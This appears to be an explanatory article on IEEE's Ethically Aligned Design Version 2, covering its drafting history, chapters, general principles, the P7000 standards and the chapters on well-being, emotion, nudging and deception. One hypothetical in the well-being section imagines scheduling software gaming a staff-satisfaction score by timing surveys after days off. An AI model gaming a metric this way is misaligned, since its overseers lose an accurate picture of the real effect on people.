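# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, Version 2 (December 2017)

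## What Ethically Aligned Design is and what changed in Version 2

Ethically Aligned Design is a set of recommendations on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, including driverless cars, care robots, medical diagnosis software and chatbots. Committees of volunteers wrote it under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries. IEEE published Version 1 in December 2016, Version 2 in December 2017 and the First Edition in 2019. The first two were drafts, and IEEE invited the public to send written comments on each.

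Version 2 expanded the draft from eight chapters to thirteen. IEEE also used it to respond to criticism of Version 1, especially the complaint that it reflected a Western point of view.

### The initiative and its authority

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems produced Ethically Aligned Design. According to IEEE's background sheet for Version 2, the initiative launched in April 2016, and its work is to write and revise the document and to propose new technical standards. Raja Chatila chaired the initiative, Kay Firth-Butterfield was vice-chair and John C. Havens was executive director.

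The initiative worked under Industry Connections, a programme of the IEEE Standards Association, which produces IEEE's technical standards and had over 1,200 in force in 2017. Industry Connections groups develop ideas about a new technology, some of which may later enter a formal standards project. The documents they publish are not standards. The *Executive Summary* of Version 2 states this in capital letters and adds that IEEE supplies the document "AS IS" and "WITH ALL FAULTS".

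Version 2 is not a position, policy statement or formal report of IEEE. It is also not a code of conduct, since engineers already have those. Chatila made a similar point about the first draft in an interview quoted in Inverse's *IEEE's A.I. Guidelines Will Usher in a World of Ethical Robots*: "No hard-coded rules are really possible."

One further disclaimer concerns the authors themselves. Committee members "may not have achieved final concurrence" on the content, IEEE warns, and a name on a committee list shows membership and nothing more. In the equivalent notice of 2016 the word was "consensus". The likeliest reason for the change is that consensus has a formal meaning in standards work, and the committees had not yet voted on anything. (IEEE planned those votes for the final version.)

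This affects how the text should be cited. For example, one committee suggested that companies appoint a Chief Values Officer to help engineering teams take values into account. The committee's members were volunteers, some of whom may have disagreed with the suggestion, and IEEE printed it for comment, so it would be wrong to cite it as an IEEE recommendation.

IEEE gave the draft some institutional backing. Its general counsel, Eileen Lach, reviewed the whole document, and IEEE released it under a Creative Commons licence that lets any organisation adopt parts of it for non-commercial use.

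### How a chapter works

Each chapter is the work of one committee, and all the chapters are divided into sections with the same format. Each section opens with an issue, which is a problem or question stated in a line or two, followed by a background passage that explains it. The section then gives one or more candidate recommendations and usually a reading list. "Candidate" means that the recommendations are not final.

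IEEE's *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, a chapter of Version 2, opens with a typical issue, "Inadequate integration of ethics in A/IS-related degree programs" (A/IS means autonomous and intelligent systems). In the background passage, the committee argues that engineers tend to treat ethical decisions as another kind of technical problem and struggle with ethical language because it does not translate neatly into mathematics or code. It partly blames universities, which too often confine ethics to a stand-alone course with little practice in making decisions. The candidate recommendation is to make ethics a core subject from the earliest appropriate level and for all advanced degrees, with support from accreditation bodies and curricula that draw on philosophers, artists, psychologists and lawyers as well as engineers.

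In Version 1 the same committee stated the issue as "Ethics is not part of degree programs". That was too strong, since a stand-alone ethics course is still part of a degree, and the new wording is easier to defend. But the recommendation remains loose, because it gives no number of hours and no test that an accreditation body could apply.

Another, more definite candidate is the Law committee's suggestion in Version 1 that states consider a payment scheme for people harmed by AI, modeled on workers' compensation. Victims would need to show only an actual loss and reasonable proof that the AI caused it. In return for quicker and easier payment, they would receive less than a court might award. The committee offered this as one of seven options and told readers they could choose "any or all" of them, which suggests how provisional the format was.

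### Version 1 and the comments on it

IEEE released Version 1 on 13 December 2016, eight months after launching the initiative. Two days later, Alan Winfield (2016), co-chair of the General Principles committee, wrote in a blog post that members had held most meetings by phone, on a very demanding timetable, and that many first met in person in The Hague at the end of August. He compared the draft to the Requests for Comments that defined the internet, which engineers circulated so that others could improve them.

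Eight committees and more than a hundred contributors produced the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). It invited comments until 6 March 2017, to be published by 10 April. The committees planned to consider them around the time of a meeting at the University of Texas at Austin on 5 and 6 June, with a second version to follow in the autumn.

Version 1 drew more than 200 pages of comments. Many readers wanted the committees to agree on what their key terms meant. Many also found the draft, in IEEE's summary, "fairly 'Western'" in its cultural orientation. IEEE accepted this criticism, noting that the first hundred or so members came largely from North America and the European Union.

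The comments confirmed a gap that the initiative had already acknowledged. Version 1 stated in a note on membership that most of its authors came from North America and Europe and that they needed to widen their cultural horizons. The Economics and Humanitarian Issues committee had gone further and listed the need for more active representation of developing nations as one of its issues.

Some organised comment came from outside the West. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) collects participants' comments from a workshop on Version 1 organised by Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura. It is dated 22 May 2017, eleven weeks after the formal deadline but two weeks before the Austin meeting.

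### How IEEE responded

IEEE had planned to accept or review every comment on Version 1 directly, but says it was "happily" overwhelmed by the number it received. It turned to broader measures instead, so Version 2 is not a point-by-point reply to critics of Version 1. IEEE put off designing a rigorous method for handling the comments on both drafts until work on the final version.

The most visible measure was recruitment. Membership grew from about 100 to more than 250. New members came from China, Korea, Japan, Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and Israel, and more joined from the United States and the European Union. IEEE also mentions India in its background sheet. At least 400 other people had joined the working groups on related standards.

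It is hard to judge how far this shifted the balance, because IEEE named the countries but did not give the number of members from each. The number of continents does not show a change either, since IEEE described its experts in both drafts as coming from "all but one continent".

IEEE took several smaller steps as well:

- It supported members who translated the executive summary of Version 1 into other languages.
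- It commissioned a report from newer members on the state of A/IS ethics in their regions.
- It published *Becoming a Leader in Global Ethics*, a report by Sara Mattingly-Jordan that drew on the comments.
- It set up an Outreach Committee to find and include work by women, people of color, students and other groups.

Version 1 had already announced a committee on classical ethics, along with a plan to look beyond Western ethics to Buddhism, Confucianism and other traditions. IEEE also counted this new committee as part of its response to the comments, which may have made the committee's work more urgent but did not prompt its creation.

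IEEE created a Glossary Committee to address the complaint about terms. *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Jordan, Day and Ingram, 2017) is the resulting first draft, dated October 2017. IEEE released it together with Version 2, so it could do little to harmonise that version's chapters. IEEE hoped to settle the definitions by mid-2018 and apply them in the final text.

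Version 2 replaced Version 1's term "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems" (AI/AS) with "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS), on the grounds that nobody needs the term "artificial intelligence" to discuss technologies that extend human intelligence or drive robots. The new term was meant to cover machine learning, robotics and intelligent systems engineering. IEEE also renamed the initiative to match. It had been called the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems.

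The switch was incomplete. "AI" still appears in the Methodologies chapter, and one of the standards projects kept the old phrase in its title. IEEE also used the old subtitle when it later published the comments on Version 2.

The mission statement also changed, and this change was arguably more important. The 2016 mission was to educate, train and empower "every technologist" to put ethical considerations first. In 2017, IEEE changed "every technologist" to "every stakeholder" and added governments to the bodies that "stakeholder" covers.

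### The thirteen chapters

Version 2 revises all eight original chapters and adds five. By IEEE's count, the number of issues and candidate recommendations rose from over 80 to over 120.

| Chapter | Subject | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| General Principles | High-level principles for all A/IS | Revised from Version 1 |
| Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems | Identifying a community's norms and building them into systems | Revised from Version 1 |
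| Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design | Education, company practice and design methods | Revised from Version 1 |
| Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Risks from systems with broad human-level or greater ability | Revised from Version 1 |
| Personal Data and Individual Access Control | Consent and people's control over their data | Revised from Version 1 |
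| Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems | Human control of weapons, and accountability for their use | Revised from Version 1 |
| Economics/Humanitarian Issues | Jobs, retraining and unequal access to technology | Revised from Version 1 |
| Law | Liability, transparency and individual rights | Revised from Version 1 |
| Affective Computing | Technology that detects, influences or simulates emotion | New; announced in Version 1 |
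| Policy | Government policy and public understanding | New; announced in Version 1 |
| Classical Ethics in A/IS | Ethical traditions, Western and non-Western | New; announced in Version 1 |
| Mixed Reality | Technology that blends virtual and physical worlds | New; announced in Version 1 |
| Well-being | Measures of progress beyond profit and GDP | New; not among the committees announced in Version 1 |

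Autonomous weapons were not a new topic in Version 2, although lists of its additions sometimes include them. They were the subject of the sixth of Version 1's eight chapters, in which the chapter's committee set out eleven issues, including the risk of rapid escalation and the ease of using such weapons covertly.

Four of the five new chapters were in preparation before anyone had commented on Version 1. Its closing pages introduce four new committees and describe the issues each had begun to work on. The policy committee was then called Effective Policymaking for Innovative Communities Involving Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems, or EpicAI. The committee for the fifth chapter, on well-being, is not among the four. Version 1 already had "wellbeing" in its subtitle and proposed it as the measure of progress for "the algorithmic age", but had no chapter on how to measure it.

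Five committees, for drafting, industry, communications, the glossary and outreach, supported the thirteen chapter committees. The leadership overlapped a good deal. Firth-Butterfield co-chaired the committees on law, policy, economics and drafting, and Havens co-chaired those on personal data and well-being.

### The standards projects

The initiative's second purpose was to feed ideas into formal standards, and this work grew faster than the text. The number of standards projects rose from three in Version 1 to eleven in Version 2, which together form the IEEE P7000 series. The "P" marks a project, meaning that IEEE had approved work on a standard that did not yet exist.

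| Project | What the standard would provide | Named in |
|---|---|---|
| P7000 | A process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design | Versions 1 and 2 |
| P7001 | Ways to make the decisions of autonomous systems understandable | Versions 1 and 2 |
| P7002 | Requirements for managing privacy in systems that collect personal data | Versions 1 and 2 |
| P7003 | Steps for avoiding negative bias in algorithms | Version 2 |
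| P7004 | Rules for handling data about children and students | Version 2 |
| P7005 | Guidelines for employers' use of employee data | Version 2 |
| P7006 | A personal AI agent through which people set terms for the use of their data | Version 2 |
| P7007 | Shared concepts and definitions for the ethical design of robots | Version 2 |
| P7008 | Methods for the ethical design of "nudges", suggestions meant to influence behaviour or emotion | Version 2 |
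| P7009 | Methods for designing and testing systems that fail safely | Version 2 |
| P7010 | Measures of well-being for people whom A/IS affect | Version 2 |

IEEE announced its approval of the last three projects, P7008, P7009 and P7010, on 20 November, just before the new draft came out. Intellectual Property Watch's *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017) reprints the announcement. Two of the projects overlap with new chapters. P7010 covers much of the same ground as the well-being chapter, and Havens led both efforts. P7008 addresses nudging, which the affective computing committee was also studying.

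A standard can be far more exact than a candidate recommendation. P7009, for instance, was to include procedures for measuring and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. The eleven projects cover the chapters unevenly. Four concern personal data, but none is specifically about autonomous weapons or AGI, although both subjects have had a chapter since Version 1. All three projects named in Version 1 later became published standards.

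### Release date and comment period

IEEE published Version 2 on Tuesday 12 December 2017, though its summary gives only the month and year. Calvo and Peters (2017), who were among the contributors, give the exact date in *Engineers, philosophers and sociologists release ethical design guidelines for future technology*, and IEEE's background sheet also has that date. The first submission in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* is dated 14 December, and TechCentral.ie's *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers rethink AI* (2017) reported the release as that week's news on Friday 15 December.

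The original deadline for comments was 12 March 2018. *The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2018), a web page from January of that year, quotes IEEE's call for comments with that date, and Inverse had reported it in December 2017. A later copy of Version 2 gives 7 May 2018, exactly eight weeks later. IEEE most likely extended the comment period after the draft came out, and 7 May appears to have been the final deadline.

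## The general principles in Version 1, Version 2 and the First Edition

The General Principles chapter sets out rules for every kind of A/IS, and the other chapters deal with the details. The list grew from four principles in Version 1 to five in Version 2 and eight in the First Edition.

| Subject | Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Human Benefit | Human Rights | Human Rights |
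| Well-being | None | Well-being | Well-being |
| Who answers for harm | Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability |
| Explaining decisions | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
| Misuse | Education and Awareness | Awareness of Misuse | Awareness of Misuse |
| Control of personal data | None | None | Data Agency |
| Evidence that a system works | None | None | Effectiveness |
| Skill of the people running it | None | None | Competence |

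No principle disappeared along the way, although three changed their names.

### What the changes do

The new names are mostly improvements. "Human benefit" was vague, because a system can benefit most people while wronging a few. "Human rights" refers to treaties that governments have signed, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But the change was smaller than it looks, because Version 1 already cited the same treaties under the old title.

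Under "responsibility", Version 1 asks how to assure that AI/AS "are accountable", which implies that the systems themselves can answer for the harm they cause. Version 2 places the duty on the people who design and operate A/IS. The First Edition calls for a way to divide blame between those who design and manufacture a system and those who operate it.

Version 1 proposed to address misuse by teaching the public about it. For example, police officers who give safety talks in schools could also run workshops on AI. The First Edition keeps the workshops but starts with the creators, who should learn how people might misuse a system and design it to reduce opportunities for misuse.

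In IEEE's collection of comments on Version 2, the engineer Emil Vlad argued that the misuse principle neglected safety. Vlad distinguished safety, which deals with unintentional misuse, from security, which deals with intentional misuse. The First Edition covers both by referring to "deliberate or accidental misuse", though Vlad's comment may not have prompted that wording.

Well-being joined the list in Version 2 and asks developers to treat it as a main measure of success. The First Edition then added three principles:

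- **Data agency:** People should be able to appoint an online agent that decides, case by case, who may process their data and for what purpose.
- **Effectiveness:** Creators should define measures of how well a system works, and make the results available to users, safety certifiers and regulators. Where the figures come from samples, they should account for sampling error.
- **Competence:** Creators should specify what operators need to know, and operators should make sure they have access to that expertise before they start.

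Data agency, already the subject of a chapter, becomes a principle. Effectiveness and competence are larger additions, because the earlier lists dealt at length with explaining a system after something goes wrong, and much less with whether it works or whether the person running it is qualified.

These two principles probably came from the Law committee. Its co-chair, Nicolas Economou, also sat on the General Principles committee, and the legal part of IEEE's 2019 summary calls for standards of transparency, competence, accountability and evidence of effectiveness.

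The First Edition also has a more commanding tone. In the drafts, the committee framed each issue as a question. In the 2019 edition, seven of the eight principles use "shall", which marks a requirement in IEEE's technical standards. The transparency principle uses "should", which marks a recommendation. This exception may be an accident of drafting, but transparency is also arguably the hardest of the eight to achieve.

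### Human rights and human control

In Version 1, IEEE listed three concerns under this principle. A system should respect human rights, dignity and cultural diversity. It must be verifiably safe and secure throughout its working life. If it causes harm, people must always be able to find the root cause. The principle did not address rights for machines or human control over them.

Version 2 adds recommendations that A/IS should not, for the foreseeable future, receive rights and privileges equal to human rights, and that they should always be subordinate to human judgment and control. The first recommendation addressed a debate of the time. In February 2017, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

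IEEE kept both the refusal of equal rights and the demand for human control in the First Edition. The refusal holds "for the foreseeable future", so a later generation could revisit it, but the demand for human control has no end date.

The meaning of "control" is less clear. A workable reading is that people must be able to overrule or stop the system. The First Edition's competence principle supports this reading, since under it creators should let operators override A/IS "in appropriate circumstances". A stricter reading, that a person must approve every action, would rule out automatic emergency braking, which is useful because it acts faster than the driver.

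### The accountability register

The most concrete proposal under accountability is a register in which a system's makers and operators record its intended use, training data, sensors, algorithms, process graphs, model features, user interfaces, actuators (the parts that move or act) and optimization goals. These goals include the loss function or reward function, which gives the score that training is meant to lower or raise.

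All nine items were already in IEEE's Version 1, and the First Edition keeps them. The First Edition also lists the training environment alongside the training data, and adds that the register's purpose is to ensure anyone can always find out who is legally responsible for a particular system.

The list does not fit that purpose very well because none of the nine items is the name of a manufacturer or operator, though the name would presumably go on the form anyway. More seriously, the committee did not specify who would keep the register, who could read it, or whether makers would have to update it when they changed the software. Companies might also object to publishing their algorithms and training data, and the chapter has no provision for trade secrets.

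The first recommendation on accountability in Version 2 is that legislatures and courts should clarify who is responsible for what. In the comments that IEEE published, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan found it "a bit disappointing" that the committee passed the problem to governments and gave no role to universities or professional societies.

This is a fair criticism of a text written under a professional society, and the First Edition does not really answer it. The First Edition keeps the recommendation but asks for legal clarity before development, whereas Version 1 asked for it during development. Its list of groups that should help set new norms includes insurers, investors, lawyers and users, but still omits universities and professional societies.

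### Five audiences for transparency

In all three texts, the committee treats transparency as something owed to particular people, who need different things. IEEE had identified five audiences by Version 1:

- **Users** need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why.
- **Certifiers** need to examine the system's processes before they approve it.
- **Accident investigators** need to trace the internal process that led to an accident.
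- **Courts**, including lawyers, juries and expert witnesses, need evidence on which to base a decision.
- **The public** needs enough information to have confidence in a disruptive technology such as driverless cars.

The committee suggested tools for users, certifiers and investigators, but none specifically for courts or the public. Users of a care robot could press a "why-did-you-do-that" button. Certifiers could see the algorithms and how the makers had verified them. Investigators could use a secure record of sensor data and internal states, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder.

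The First Edition keeps the audiences and the tools, with small changes. It widens the second group from certifiers to creators in general and adds a warning that transparency may take up a significant part of a system's development budget.

### A care robot that injures a patient

Suppose a nursing home uses a robot to move patients from bed to wheelchair. The robot lowers a patient before the wheelchair is in place, and the patient falls and breaks a hip. If the register existed, it could help in the following ways.

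| Register item | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Whether the maker sold the robot for lifting people or only for carrying supplies |
| Training data and environment | Whether the robot had practised in rooms as cramped as this one |
| Sensors and data sources | Whether it had any means of detecting a misplaced wheelchair |
| Algorithms | What method it used to locate the wheelchair |
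| Process graphs | Whether it had to check the wheelchair's position before lowering the patient |
| Model features | Which measurements it used to judge that the wheelchair was ready |
| User interfaces | What the nurse could see, and whether there was a stop button within reach |
| Actuators and outputs | How fast and how forcefully the arms could move |
| Optimization goals | Whether training had rewarded speed over gentle handling |

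The maker would have registered nearly all of this information before the accident. It describes how the robot should work but not what the robot did that morning. The five audiences are relevant to that missing account.

The nurse presses the button and learns, for example, that the robot mistook a folded blanket for the seat. A certifier wants to know how the maker tested the robot's ability to recognise a wheelchair, so that they can decide whether to withdraw approval. An investigator goes through the stored data from the seconds before the fall, partly to check what the nurse was told, because a simple explanation for users can easily be wrong.

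A court then has to divide the blame. If the robot could not tell a blanket from a seat, the maker looks responsible. If the manual included an instruction to clear the area first but the home never trained the nurse, much of the blame shifts to the home. Patients in other homes want to know whether their robots have the same fault. The First Edition's effectiveness principle would help them, because IEEE asks creators to collect results across many deployments as well as for single machines.

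The example also shows a conflict with privacy, because the most useful record for the investigator may be video from a patient's bedroom. The General Principles chapter recommends storing such data securely but sets no limit on how long a home may keep it or who may watch it.

### Must every decision be explainable?

Version 1 defined a transparent system as one in which people can discover how and why it made a particular decision. The First Edition made this a general requirement that the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable". Its accountability principle goes further and calls for an "unambiguous rationale". The opening list of principles applies this to "all decisions made", but the heading of the accountability section omits "all".

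Vlad had objected to demands of this kind a year earlier, in two comments on the chapters about embedding values and methodologies, both in IEEE's collection. Vlad distinguished transparency from intelligibility. A company can disclose everything about a deep neural network, and people may still be unable to understand it. Better engineering cannot always fix this, because engineers often use such systems for problems that are too complex for people to solve, and the solutions may be just as hard to follow.

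The robot's maker could fill in all nine items of the register and still not know why the network mistook a blanket for a seat.

If "basis" means the inputs, the software version and the calculations, a maker who keeps good records can nearly always produce it. But if it means a reason that a nurse or a judge could assess, there may not be one in any usable form. The First Edition's definition, which includes "how and why", seems to require such a reason, and an "unambiguous rationale" certainly does.

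Vlad concluded that opacity is mainly a matter of weighing risks against benefits, provided that everyone affected is informed and takes part in the decision. This is less convincing, because a frail patient may have little say in whether the home uses a robot, and deciding how much risk to impose on other people is itself an ethical question.

IEEE acknowledges the problem in the First Edition, writing in the transparency section that some tasks "may defy simple explanation". In the competence section, it writes that machine learning might leave no clear record of how a system reached its current state, and that operators may lack the access or expertise to read any record that exists. But IEEE neither exempts opaque systems from the principle in this chapter nor advises against using them where the stakes are high.

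It does offer some protection that doesn't depend on an explanation. Operators should know when to question a system and when to overrule it, and creators should publish evidence of how well it performs. Vlad had proposed something similar in a comment on the General Principles chapter, suggesting that it build on the safety rules engineers already use for automated systems. One of these rules, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as what it replaces. Under that rule, the nursing home would check whether the robot drops patients more often than nurses with a hoist do. It could do this without understanding the network, but the result would not help a court explain a particular fall.

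### From principles to standards

Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, suggested in IEEE's collection that the principles needed a page of simple questions, including "what will we not do?" She predicted such a page would change behaviour more than a full report. IEEE put most of its effort into standards instead.

IEEE 7001, the standard on transparency, covers physical systems such as care robots and software such as chatbots. IEEE is particularly interested in systems that could cause physical, psychological, economic, reputational or other harm. The standard describes levels of transparency that an assessor can measure and test, as Version 1 had recommended.

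Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft in *IEEE P7001*, listing five groups with an interest in transparency: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. These are essentially the five audiences that Winfield's committee named in Version 1. Each group has its own scale, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5.

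The scales make the principle easier to apply to opaque systems. An assessor can record that a robot keeps an excellent log for investigators but gives users poor explanations, without deciding whether every decision is discoverable. The scales also help distinguish a record from an explanation. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars with simple event recorders, from which investigators learned what had gone wrong but not why.

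IEEE authorised the project on 7 December 2016, six days before it released Version 1, but took more than five years to finish the standard. According to IEEE (2022), the board approved it on 8 December 2021 and IEEE published it on 4 March 2022. The standard is free to download, and the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed it as active in June 2026.

IEEE 7000 covers the design process. A team using it works out where and how people will use a planned system, identifies the values at stake, ranks them and turns them into requirements. For the care robot, a concern for dignity might become a requirement to announce each movement and wait for the patient to agree. Digital Watch's *IEEE launches standard addressing ethical concerns during system design* describes turning values into requirements as one of the standard's main functions.

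IEEE (2021) approved the standard on 16 June 2021 and published it that September. It became an international standard, numbered 24748-7000, in November 2022. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) warn that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to be fair or to protect privacy. A company could therefore follow the process carefully and still build a biased system. In August 2026, IEEE listed the international version as within its ten-year life, and the working group had no active projects.

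Neither standard is binding unless a law, a contract or a company's own policy makes it so, and a company could in principle assess itself. In the comments that IEEE collected, Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer, had cited banking, car manufacturing and tobacco as failures of self-regulation and asked for unbiased checks by third parties.

In a note in the First Edition, IEEE announces its Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which it later renamed CertifAIEd. The programme assesses products and services against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. In the same note, IEEE argues that public authorities should take part in certification or control it, as they do for other technical systems. IEEE's programme is voluntary and run by a professional association, so it does not meet that standard by itself.

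### Early evidence from industry

The publication dates of IEEE's standards are much easier to find than evidence that anyone builds systems differently because of them. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to look at practice in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, a case study of five companies. They found a gap between research on AI ethics and what the companies did.

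Five companies are too few to show how common the gap was. The study also came out months after the First Edition and two years before IEEE 7000, so it is best read as describing industry before the standards existed. To judge the standards' effect, researchers would need to compare products whose makers used them with similar products whose makers did not.

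## The new chapters on well-being, emotion, ethical traditions and policy

IEEE added five chapters in Version 2 and kept four of them in the First Edition, those on well-being, affective computing, classical ethics and policy. It dropped the chapter on mixed reality. The well-being chapter had the clearest practical result, because IEEE published a standard on the same subject less than three years later.

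### Well-being as a measure of success

Companies usually judge a product by profit, and governments judge an economy by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces. The well-being committee argued that these figures are not enough, because both can rise while people's lives get worse. Suppose a retailer uses software that matches staff shifts to expected sales and changes them at a day's notice. Profit goes up, but the staff sleep badly and struggle to arrange child care, which neither profit nor GDP measures.

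The rationale for the original standards project, as given in StandICT.eu's *Wellbeing Metrics Standard for Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, overstates this argument. It says that innovation is "impossible to quantify" without measures of mental and emotional health, but people routinely quantify innovation by counting patents or sales. In the First Edition, IEEE makes the more defensible claim that profit, GDP, consumption and occupational safety are important but incomplete measures.

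Version 2 defines well-being as satisfaction with life, the conditions of life, and a balance of positive and negative feeling. The definition draws on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and requires two kinds of evidence. Satisfaction and feelings are subjective, so researchers have to ask people about them, but they can measure conditions such as income or air quality without asking anyone's opinion. Each kind of evidence can correct the other. For example, a shop assistant who has got used to erratic shifts may report being satisfied while still sleeping five hours a night.

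Many well-being measures already exist. *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, the IEEE Global Initiative's appendix to the First Edition, sorts them into measures from positive psychology, governments and international bodies, business, and crowdsourced data.

Version 2 also warns that scores invite numerical optimisation. Engineers often build A/IS to raise a number, and a well-being score could be used as that number. If the retailer set its software to raise staff satisfaction, the software might learn to send the survey the morning after a day off, which would improve the score without changing the shifts.

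Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, had a related objection. One of Version 2's stated goals was to "prioritize metrics of well-being", and Downes called it "a basic error" to substitute metrics for outcomes. The wording of the First Edition's well-being principle avoids this error by requiring creators to adopt increased human well-being as "a primary success criterion". A product that makes people's lives worse fails this criterion even if it sells well. But "a primary" criterion leaves room for others, and the principle does not settle what a company should do when well-being and profit conflict.

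Two of the comments IEEE published in 2018 dealt with measurement. Rivoire was "very happy" to see well-being treated as central to progress, but asked what the baseline was. The baseline matters because the retailer cannot tell whether its software harmed anyone's sleep unless it knows how people slept before. Vlad wanted health, safety and security named as parts of well-being, partly because engineers already know how to manage them. IEEE's 2019 summary instead lists occupational safety among the conventional measures that well-being metrics should go beyond.

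### How IEEE 7010 works

The P7010 project became IEEE 7010, a method for assessing how A/IS affect human well-being. According to IEEE (2020), the board approved it on 5 March 2020 and IEEE published it on 1 May. It is a "recommended practice", which is weaker than a full standard because its provisions are mostly recommendations rather than requirements.

In outline, an assessment works as follows:

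1. The team identifies who will use the system and whom else it will affect, including users and uses that it did not intend. It consults these people.
2. It chooses indicators that fit the likely effects from well-being indices already in scientific use.
3. It collects data on those indicators.
4. It uses the results to improve the product and manage risks, and then measures again.

The retailer would start with its staff and their families. It might discover an unintended use, such as managers consulting the scheduling data to decide whom to dismiss. It could then track sleep, time with family and satisfaction with work in shops with and without the software. If sleep got worse only in the shops with the software, the retailer could require two weeks' notice of any change.

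Musikanski (2020), who chaired the working group and co-chaired the First Edition's well-being committee, describes the standard's collection of indicators as nearly encyclopedic. A long list helps teams that have never measured well-being, but it also lets a company choose the indicators that make its product look good. The main safeguard is consultation, which the company itself runs.

There is little evidence so far on whether such assessments change products. *IEEE 7010* (2020), an article by members of the working group, acknowledges that little is known about how to build well-being measurement into organisations, and presents the standard as initial guidance. IEEE still lists the standard as active and offers it for free, but the working group has no current projects. IEEE makes standards inactive after ten years without a revision, so this one will need revising by about 2030 to stay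 active.

### Machines that read or imitate emotion

Version 2's chapter on emotion and technology, *Affective Computing*, addresses five concerns: cultural differences, intimate relationships, nudging and deception, human flourishing, and machines with their own emotions.

The committee warns that a robot that stands close, holds eye contact and makes small talk may seem friendly in one country and hostile or insincere in another. Facial expressions may not be universal either, so software trained on faces from one culture may misread people from another. The committee recommends that designers make social behaviour easy to change from place to place, as they already do with language settings.

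It also recommends that systems detect when their values differ from those of the people around them, and adapt. This is much riskier, because in a community that expects women to defer to men, a system that adapted fully would treat women as subordinates, which the human rights principle forbids. The committee did not say where adaptation should stop.

In a comment on the Methodologies chapter, Vlad suggested that makers should instead supply systems that are as ethically neutral as possible, and that users should load their own values as settings. The ideal system would be like a knife, which people can use for good or bad. This arrangement makes it clearer who is responsible, but a machine that talks to a child every day is much less neutral than a knife. The committee worried that children could learn values from such machines that differ from those of their community.

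The committee's discussion of intimacy is mainly about sex robots, which in 2017 were expensive silicone dolls with some sensors and rudimentary AI. These robots might reduce human trafficking and the spread of disease, but might also encourage men to objectify women and disrupt relationships between people. The committee recommends regulating them in line with local culture and opposes a ban. It says designers should not isolate users from human companions, encourage criminal behaviour, or manipulate users psychologically unless the users know about it and have opted in. The rules about isolation and manipulation apply equally well to companion chatbots, although the committee had robots in mind.

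The section on human flourishing is partly about the workplace. The committee argues that organisations may become brittle if they replace too many people with AI, because employees and customers often come up with solutions that the leadership did not foresee. It recommends keeping a core of human employees at every level of decision-making and giving customers a person to contact. It also fears that easier monitoring will erode individual autonomy, for example if people stop expressing opinions because someone might use their words against them years later. It therefore recommends that organisations limit how much data they hold on individuals and how old that data can be. The committee does not specify these limits or how large the core of employees should be.

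Simulated emotions can make machines easier to work with, but they can also lead people to bond too closely with a machine and trust it too much. The committee recommends that companies never market AI as a person and that they make clear it is artificial, at least at the point of sale. The committee allows an exception for uses such as emotional therapy, where the system may need to conceal how it works during a session, as long as responsible people can inspect the system.

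The committee supports this with the much stronger claim that there is no coherent sense in which engineers can make an AI suffer, because they could always avoid or remove the suffering. This doesn't follow. Even if engineers could leave suffering out, they might not have done so, and they might not recognise it if they hadn't. The recommendations don't depend on this claim, since buyers should know that they are buying a machine in any case.

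The First Edition is stricter than Version 2 about emotional harm. The committee warned in Version 2 that machines "could" cause harm by amplifying or damping human emotion, and IEEE's 2019 summary states that they "should not" do so.

### When a machine may nudge or deceive

A nudge changes people's behaviour subtly, without forcing them to do anything. The IEEE Global Initiative suggests that nudging might be appropriate in teaching children, treating drug dependency and health care. Its main conditions are:

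- Designers should analyse the ethics of a nudge before they release the system.
- Users should opt in, with explicit consent.
- Users should be able to tell a nudge that promotes healthy eating, for example, from one that exploits them for commercial gain.
- The system should keep records, including users' responses where feasible.
- Children and other vulnerable people should have extra protection when they cannot give informed consent or when consent is not enough.

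Nudges often work best when people do not notice them, but asking for consent need not defeat the purpose, because people can agree to a programme of nudges without noticing each one. Someone might ask a shopping app in January to steer them towards healthier food and forget about it by March. The committee left open the harder question of whether the January consent still counts in March, which the P7008 project on ethical nudging would have needed to answer.

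The committee was more cautious about nudging people for someone else's benefit, such as a robot that encourages its owner to give to charity. It asked designers to disclose who is meant to benefit and whether they plan to use deception or manipulation, but it did not decide whether nudging for others' benefit is acceptable.

The rules on deception are stricter. In general, a machine may deceive a person only for that person's benefit. The designer must give a reasonable justification, and an external authority must approve it. Users must also opt in and know when the system may deceive them. The committee's examples are search and rescue, elder care and child care.

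Suppose a care robot's user has dementia and keeps asking for her late husband. Telling her that he has died would distress her each time, so the robot says he is out. The benefit is clear, and an ethics board could approve the practice. Consent is harder, because she may no longer understand what she is agreeing to. She could have agreed earlier in her illness, but a person trapped under a collapsed building has no such opportunity. Taken literally, the opt-in rule therefore excludes some of the cases that the committee gives as reasons for allowing deception.

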